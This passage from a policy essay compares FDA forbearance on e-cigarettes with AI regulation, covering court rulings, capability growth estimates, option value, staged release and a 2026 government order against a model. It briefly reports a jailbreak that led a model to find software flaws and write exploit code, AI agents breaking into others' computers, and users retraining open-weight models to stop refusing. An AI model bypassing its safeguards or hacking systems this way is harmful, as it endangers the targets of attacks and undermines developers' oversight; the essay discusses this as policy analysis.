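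| 2019 | 27.5% | Lost in court over the postponement |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Acted against flavored cartridges and received applications |
| 2024 | 7.8% | Continued to reject most flavored products |

Use more than doubled in the two years after the 2017 postponement, and a court later found that the delay had played a role, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration*. But the dates don't fit that explanation very well. Under the 2016 timetable, a company that applied by November 2018 could have kept selling until November 2019, so its products would still have been on sale during the 2018 and 2019 surveys, which researchers carried out in the first half of each year.

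The 2017 decision could have contributed in other ways. Had the FDA kept the November 2018 deadline, weaker companies might have missed it and left the market, and stronger ones, expecting an imminent review, might have tried harder to keep teenagers away. The FDA's broader choice not to enforce the 2016 rule against existing products mattered more. Juul, the brand most closely associated with the surge, went on sale in 2015 and could stay on sale only because of that choice. Even so, use had already grown tenfold between 2011 and 2015, before the FDA had a rule to enforce. The evidence is therefore strong that use grew while the FDA held back, but only moderate that its inaction caused the growth.

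### A court ends the postponement

Health groups and pediatricians sued in 2018. On 15 May 2019, Paul Grimm, a federal judge in Maryland, ruled that the postponement was unlawful. The FDA had described it as enforcement discretion, but Grimm called it a "wholesale suspension" of the application requirements, according to FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings*. The suspension amounted to changing the rule, so it did not get the protection that courts usually give to decisions not to enforce.

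The companies had planned around the later date, but Grimm wrote that they had long known they would have to apply, and that if they had put off preparing, any hardship was "of their own making". The same could be said of many AI companies with complaints pending against them.

The American Lung Association, one of the plaintiffs, emphasized that passage in its statement on the ruling, *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review of E-Cigarettes*.

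The plaintiffs asked Grimm to set a new deadline of four months. The FDA replied that this would overwhelm its staff with poor applications and abruptly remove products from the market, which might send former smokers back to cigarettes. In his July order in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Food and Drug Administration*, Grimm (2019) accepted the FDA's alternative, which gave companies ten months to apply and then let their products stay on sale for up to a year during review. He had found "a shockingly low rate of filings" and doubted that the industry would act without a deadline.

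This is an example of the second link, and the order gives a rough idea of its strength, since users' dependence on nicotine delayed the remedy but didn't prevent it. Because of that dependence and the FDA's workload, the order gave the companies six months more than the plaintiffs had proposed. The pandemic added another four, which moved the deadline to 9 September 2020.

### Millions of applications

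By the deadline, companies had applied for more than 6.5 million products. The number is so large partly because every combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size can count as a separate product. One company accounted for about two-thirds of the products.

The FDA resolved most applications within a year, but it left several leading brands undecided, including Juul. It ordered Juul off the market in June 2022, suspended the order within two weeks, withdrew it in 2024 and authorized Juul's tobacco and menthol products in July 2025. By then, Juul had been on sale for ten years. The authorization followed a scientific review and wasn't a reward for staying on the market, but a company with millions of customers can more easily collect evidence that smokers switch to its product than a company that has never been allowed to sell anything.

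Congress restricted synthetic nicotine products rather than ratifying their sale. Some companies had begun using synthetic nicotine and said this put their products outside the tobacco law. In 2022 Congress brought these products under the FDA and made it illegal to sell one without authorization after 13 July of that year, even if an application was pending.

### The market and the courts in 2026

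According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the FDA has authorized 45 e-cigarettes and rejected applications for millions of products, most of them flavored. It had authorized only tobacco and menthol flavors until May 2026, when it authorized its first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes. The following month, ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported that an internal memo had raised questions about that decision.

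Many unauthorized products are also on sale. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds complain that the FDA takes years over reviews it must legally finish in 180 days, while illegal Chinese products are sold widely (Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). The companies have an obvious commercial interest, but their complaint points to a real problem with requiring approval before sale. If officials are slow to decide and don't police the shops, companies that wait for permission are at a disadvantage to those that sell without it.

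On 8 May 2026 the FDA announced that it generally would not prioritize action against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed an initial check for completeness. Applications for flavored e-cigarettes also had to include the data needed for a full review. The agency plans to publish a list of qualifying products. It argues that this policy lets it concentrate its limited resources on companies that never submitted an adequate application.

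Two months earlier, Bret Koplow, the acting head of the FDA's tobacco center, had warned that a list of pending applications could "facilitate sales of products that have not undergone any type of scientific review". He also criticized state laws that allow the sale of unauthorized products while applications are pending. Those laws are some of the strongest evidence for the third link in either history, because legislators had treated an undecided application as enough to permit sales.

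Health groups sued again in July, and either side could win. Dickos (2026), in *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit*, expects the outcome to depend on whether the judge sees the new policy as a repeat of the one Grimm struck down. The planned list helps the plaintiffs because it looks like a program that confers a benefit. The government can answer that this policy covers fewer products, guarantees nothing and leaves the FDA free to act in individual cases. Dickos notes that if the FDA loses, it could still decline to act in individual cases, as long as it didn't announce this in advance.

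Companies are already relying on the policy. The maker of Naked 100, a flavored liquid, has asked to defend the policy in court and says a reversal could force its products off the market, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*.

The FDA has also faced legal challenges for being strict. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements for flavored products. But Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* reports that a federal appeals court held that the repeated denials amounted to a rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment. The August 2026 decision overturned denials covering more than 1.2 million products, according to Anderson (2026) in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*. The FDA has now lost in court for skipping public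 comment both when it suspended the law and when it applied it.

### What smokers may have gained

Grimm noted in 2019 that, according to the FDA, there wasn't enough evidence to say whether e-cigarettes helped people quit smoking. The evidence has since improved. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, concludes with high certainty that they work better than nicotine patches or gum. It estimates that about 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with e-cigarettes succeed, compared with about 6 of every 100 who use the older aids.

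Those results come from trials of adults trying to stop smoking, so they don't show whether an unregulated market did more good than harm. Many buyers weren't trying to quit, and many had never smoked. But strict enforcement in 2016 would have removed a useful product along with a harmful one, before anyone had good evidence on how to separate them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These two histories are most useful for identifying which features affected how forbearance ended. They are not a representative sample, because both involved unusually long disputes.

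| Feature | Laboratory tests | E-cigarettes | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear legal coverage | No, according to the Texas court | Yes, from 2016 | Varies; the GDPR covers personal data, but no general American law requires approval before release |
| Speed of adoption | Decades | Teenage use more than doubled in two years | Weekly use of ChatGPT grew ninefold in just over two years |
| Ease of withdrawal | A laboratory can stop offering a test, but some patients may have no substitute | Officials have to find stock in shops and at ports | A company can change or switch off a hosted service; nobody can recall a downloaded model |

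The biggest difference was whether the law clearly covered the product. Grimm could end the postponement because the Tobacco Control Act plainly required authorization before sale, while the laboratories won because the FDA was relying on a law that didn't mention them. A European authority that applies the GDPR to a chatbot is closer to the tobacco case, although it may still have to decide a hard question about the company's legal basis. An American agency that stretches an older statute to cover AI, as the FCC did when it applied a 1991 law to AI voices, is closer to the laboratory case. The FCC at least found out quickly whether anyone would object, whereas an agency that waits 30 years to test its authority may discover only then that it needed a new law.

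Italy's block on ChatGPT and Tesla's remote recalls suggest that hosted AI should be easier to withdraw than either of the older products. Models that people can download and run themselves are more like disposable e-cigarettes, which kept arriving from abroad after the FDA had ruled against them. A narrow order can also shift demand to products it doesn't cover. When the FDA acted against flavored cartridges in 2020, it left disposable devices largely alone and later observed a tenfold increase in high-school students' use of flavored disposables.

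The older products differ most from AI in how much their users depend on them. Nicotine is addictive, so the FDA had a medical reason to fear removing products from sale suddenly, and a patient with a rare disease may have no other test. AI users can more often switch to a substitute, although some become attached to companion chatbots.

Adoption speed matters because the FDA's procedures were slow even when nobody was stalling. The agency took two years to finalize its proposed e-cigarette rule, then gave companies another two to apply. On that timetable, OpenAI would have retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT before the model's application was due.

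## What follows for acting before dangerous capabilities are relied on

A regulator could avoid ruling too late by acting earlier, but it would then know less. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but don't yet know what to change. By the time its harms are obvious, industries and habits have formed around it, so changing it is harder.

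Collingridge wanted governments to keep their mistakes correctable, not to ban technologies early. They could, for example, favor technologies whose faults come to light quickly and cost little to fix. For AI, his approach makes forecasting less important than whether anyone still could and would withdraw a system after finding it dangerous.

### The argument for acting early

The case for acting before people depend on a capability has four premises:

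1. Some AI capabilities could do severe harm.
2. Once people rely on a system, withdrawing it becomes harder.
3. Regulators decide more slowly than capabilities grow.
4. Regulators can aim early measures well enough to prevent more harm than they cause.

Computer hacking is the clearest current example of a capability that could do severe harm. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small group of partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic is less likely to be exaggerating the model's abilities because it loses sales by withholding it from most customers. AI agents had also broken into other organizations' computers before the FTC opened its 2026 inquiry.

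Most of the disputes in the earlier sections don't meet this standard. Meta's use of Facebook posts and HireVue's scoring of faces raised serious objections, but a ruling two years late could still have fixed much of the problem. The argument for early action therefore covers only a small part of AI. Even there, a dangerous capability can be useful, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them.

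Reliance makes withdrawal harder only when the burden of removal on each user grows relative to the harm. An episode in June 2026 shows how small that burden can be soon after release. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model but has stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

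Customers lost a model they had used for three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so the disruption to each user was probably small. Even so, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A company can cite its user numbers almost immediately, before many of those users have reorganized their work around the product.

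Regulators may have more time to act on robots. Liu expects robots to spread more slowly than their abilities improve, because each site needs capital, safety certification and redesigned work. But once reusable robots are installed, their makers could add new abilities through software updates faster than the responsible agencies could adapt. A warehouse might then depend on a capability that nobody had assessed when the robots arrived.

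### How far capabilities can grow during an inquiry

The best-known measure of how quickly AI capabilities grow is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

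At that rate, time horizons would double five times during an 18-month inquiry (18 ÷ 3.6), a 32-fold rise. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when the inquiry opened, the best model at the end could handle 32-hour tasks. Time horizons would still grow tenfold during a 12-month inquiry, but only by about 80% before an interim measure taken after three months.

The pace may change, and estimates of it already have. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it had studied and every 131 days since 2023. At those rates, they would grow about sevenfold or 18-fold during the same inquiry. Growth could speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes another METR report, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October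 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast.

Time horizons also cover a fairly narrow range of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that each has a clear goal a computer can check. Models do worse on messier tasks. The human times are those of skilled people who are new to the project. A 32-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for 32 hours, or that it can do most of what an employee does in a week.

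Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, he finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to show that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold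 increases. A 32-fold rise can therefore mean a small or a large gain in ability, depending on where it starts, and it doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous.

The premise that regulators are slower than AI still holds after these corrections because it depends on very little growth. Even at the slowest of the three rates, a regulator that takes 18 months to investigate a model will probably rule on a product that the company has replaced. But this applies to final decisions, and governments can move quickly when they use temporary powers. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and the American government acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. The harder problem is using those powers on the right targets.

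### How well officials can aim

The June order came quickly, but it probably didn't reduce the risk it was meant to address. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these findings are right, an attacker could easily get elsewhere whatever the order took away.

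Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so outsiders could repeat the test. The government's case is harder to examine. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticizes the government for relying on verbal evidence without reporting any expert evaluation.

The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. That is a drawback, and if weaker models could do the same things, the classifier added little safety.

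Officials may still be able to target early measures well, even though this order was badly targeted. A better test would have compared the model with what attackers already had. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. If officials had adopted such a scale before June, they could have asked for a repair and left the model running.

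Early measures are therefore most likely to work against a specific capability that people can test before release, such as breaking into a well-defended network. They work poorly against harms that emerge slowly from millions of conversations. No laboratory test in 2023 could have shown how years of talking to a companion chatbot would affect a lonely teenager.

### The case for waiting

Experience with a product can teach regulators things that no test would have shown. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that standards should come from practitioners who refine them through use. The history of complaints about ChatGPT gives this some support, because the states that sued in 2026 had far better evidence than the complainants had in 2023. However, much of that evidence existed only because users had been harmed.

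Waiting also produces knowledge only if someone collects it. The argument that waiting yields information supports a decision to wait while researchers run a study or a company reports incidents, but it doesn't support leaving a complaint unread.

Delaying a useful system also does harm, and the people harmed may never know what they missed. The June order took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to protect computers. The government restored access for a group of American organizations on 26 June, but for two weeks they had to look for flaws with weaker tools. Attackers lost much less, since Anthropic had never offered them Mythos 5.

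The bias toward the status quo that helps a disputed product stay on sale can also help a bad rule stay in force. AEI warns that licensing can come to protect established companies by keeping out newcomers. A large AI company can spread the cost of a license application over a billion users, and once it has paid, it may prefer that competitors pay too.

Technical thresholds become outdated especially quickly. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As training methods improve, companies can produce equally capable models with fewer calculations, so increasingly capable models will fall below the threshold and escape the presumption. This is another case of policy drift, and a good reason to give early rules a date by which somebody has to renew or replace them.

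### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping a choice open. They considered a developer who could build on wild land now or wait. Building can't be undone, but a developer who waits can still build later. If the developer will learn more in the meantime, the benefits of building now have to exceed those of leaving the land alone by some margin, because building gives up the chance to use that knowledge. This holds even for a developer who doesn't mind risk.

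To apply this to AI, suppose a new model has an 80% chance of being worth 10 units to society and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. A year of testing would show which, but the delay would reduce the benefits of a good model from 10 units to 8. If the model is already in use, a year's experience would also show which, but a bad model would do 5 units of harm in that year.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
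|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Test for a year, then release only if the model is good | 0.8 × 8 | 6.4 |
| Release now, and withdraw after a year if the model is bad | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 | 7 |

Testing first is much better if nobody can withdraw the model after release, but releasing it immediately is slightly better if somebody can, because people get the benefits a year earlier and the damage stays small. Option value therefore favors caution when a step can't be reversed, and speed otherwise.

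Two changes would reverse the second result. Testing first is the better choice again if users come to rely on the model and withdrawing a bad one causes more than 3 extra units of loss, or if there is less than an 88% chance that the regulator withdraws a bad model on time. The ability to withdraw a product helps little when the regulator usually leaves such cases undecided, and no regulator discussed so far has a record that would justify 88% confidence.

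The reasoning also counts against a slow approval office, because losing a year of a good medical model is as irreversible as building on wild land. Suppose the testers finish only half the time, and the models they don't finish testing are never released. Testing first is then worth only 3.2, and releasing immediately is better as long as the regulator has at least a one-in-four chance of withdrawing a bad model.

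These results depend on the invented numbers. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 30, testing first would be the better choice in almost every version. People who fear a catastrophe and people who think AI is an ordinary technology can both accept Arrow and Fisher's logic and disagree only about the size of the loss.

### Changing what happens when nobody decides

Giving regulators more staff would help them decide, but it wouldn't change what happens when they don't decide. Several legal tools change that outcome, to different degrees.

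| Remedy | What happens while nobody decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline with no penalty | The product stays on sale and the regulator is late | Regulators can miss it or rush |
| Reasoned closure | The product stays on sale, but the regulator must soon act or publish its reasons for not acting | The reasons may be thin |
| Interim measure | The restriction continues until it lapses | The regulator has to act on little evidence |
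| Approval before release | The product stays off the market | Slow reviewers block useful products |
| Expiring permission | The product comes off the market on a fixed date | Officials may keep extending it |
| Staged release | The product stays with its current group of users | Some harms appear only at a larger scale |

A deadline changes little unless the law also specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. In EU merger control, a merger counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline, which protects companies from slow officials. Under a similar rule for complaints about AI, every missed deadline would formally clear the system, which is worse for the complainant than no decision. The opposite rule, under which a missed deadline counts against the company, would encourage rivals to flood the regulator with complaints.

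Deadlines can also lower the quality of decisions. The best evidence comes from the FDA, which since 1992 has collected fees from drug companies and in return aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to about 28 times. The FDA disputed some of the data, but a 2012 article by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals and severe warnings.

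The evidence is strong enough to raise concerns about setting deadlines for AI cases, although part of the pattern could be because difficult applications may take longer. Hurried officials tend to choose the outcome that needs the least work, which for a complaint about a chatbot is usually rejection. The EU's new 15-month limit for cross-border privacy cases should therefore produce more decisions, but some may be worse than if regulators had taken longer.

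Under a rule of reasoned closure, a regulator that can't investigate a complaint would have to say so within a few months and explain why, as the EU's AI Office must when a national authority asks it to act. This would take less work than an investigation. The product would stay on sale, but the company could no longer suggest that officials had examined it and found nothing wrong. The complainant could stop waiting and go to court or to another agency.

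An interim measure gives the company a reason to hand over evidence quickly, because delay then hurts the company, as it did during the pause in Meta's AI training. But the regulator may lose its own reason to hurry, so a temporary order should probably expire after a few months unless officials can show a judge what they have found since it was issued.

Requiring approval before release reverses the default completely, but only if officials enforce the requirement. For years the FDA didn't enforce it for e-cigarettes, and the EU postponed its pre-sale rules for high-risk AI.

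Permissions that expire have a similar problem. The EU's approval of glyphosate, a common weedkiller, was due to run out in December 2022. The scientific review was late, so the Commission extended the approval for a year. It then renewed the approval for ten years. The extension was probably sensible, since farmers had planned around the product and the review later found no critical problem. But the regulator's delay kept the product on sale, which an expiry date should prevent. An expiry date works better when customers have a substitute ready.

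Staged release keeps the number of users small while people learn what a product does. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. If nobody makes a decision between stages, the product stays at its current stage, so some users get the benefits and it remains easy to withdraw. This suits AI better than a single approval does, because software companies can already control who gets a new feature. However, a trial with a few hundred trusted partners will reveal little about what teenagers or criminals would do with the product.

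### American practice in 2026

The United States moved toward staged release and prior approval in 2026 without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the order expressly avoids creating a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal website, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

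Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers against Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said it had limited the release at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Neither company had formally needed permission to release anything, but OpenAI had just seen that releasing a model without it could lead the government to use export controls.

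The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls this licensing in all but name, and the Cato Institute, which disagrees with it on most economic questions, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". Both are probably right about the leading companies. If a lab now waits for the government's go-ahead, official silence keeps a powerful model from the public, whereas a year earlier it would have let the model spread.

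People who want early action might welcome that. But the administration finished the framework in early August and didn't publish it, so outsiders don't know what a model has to pass, how long officials may take, or how a company could appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back a critic's model or favor a friend's. The concern is plausible, since Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when the controls were applied to its models. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process "grounded in technical facts".

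Secrecy also makes misreading more likely. When the government allows a model's release after a private review, customers may assume that officials found it safe, even though nobody has published such a finding. A hospital's lawyer would have more reason to assume this after a private review than after an unanswered complaint, because she would at least know that officials had looked at the model.

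The administration's other main measure depends on the companies' promises. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. It had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the ones the companies then accepted:

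- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but, as Stan points out, they don't set a deadline for the auditor to finish. An audit without a deadline can stall, just as a regulator's inquiry can, while the company can keep selling its models. A stronger accord would have stopped a company from releasing a more capable model until the auditor had reported on the last one. The companies might not have signed it, and it would also have needed a limit on how long the auditor could take.

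### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June, and change its safeguards for every user in July, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls or can cut off. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. The company can't recall those copies. Adding a new classifier to its own servers doesn't affect them either, and users with modest skills can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

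A regulator that takes 18 months to decide about a hosted model loses time, but can still order the company to change it. When a company publishes a model's weights, it makes the most important decision on the day of release. Officials can then act only against people who misuse the model, who may be anonymous or abroad. The FCC has similar trouble finding the swindlers who use AI voices. In the invented example, testing for a year before publishing the weights is worth 6.4, compared with 2 for publishing them immediately.

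As a third choice, companies can offer a model through their own servers for a year and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. Ordinary users would get most of the benefits straight away, so the delay would do less harm than keeping the model off the market. It would mainly hurt researchers who want to examine the model's inner workings and customers who can't send private data to another company's computers. A developer could give some of them early access to the weights under contract, though the weights might leak.

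One advantage of published weights is that nobody can withdraw them. Fable 5's customers abroad lost access to it in an afternoon because of a dispute they had no part in, and a hospital in Paris or Seoul could reasonably decide to depend only on models it can run itself. A rule against publishing weights would have to be narrow enough to leave such a hospital good alternatives.

Restricting a model also achieves less when a similar one is already available for download. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, had published the weights of earlier K2 models. Holding back an American model that can do no more than a published Chinese one would inconvenience its users without stopping an attacker. The case for early action is strongest for a model well ahead of anything people can download, such as Mythos 5, and weakens as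 published models catch up. Until they do, software makers can use the restricted model to find and repair flaws that everyone will later be able to exploit.
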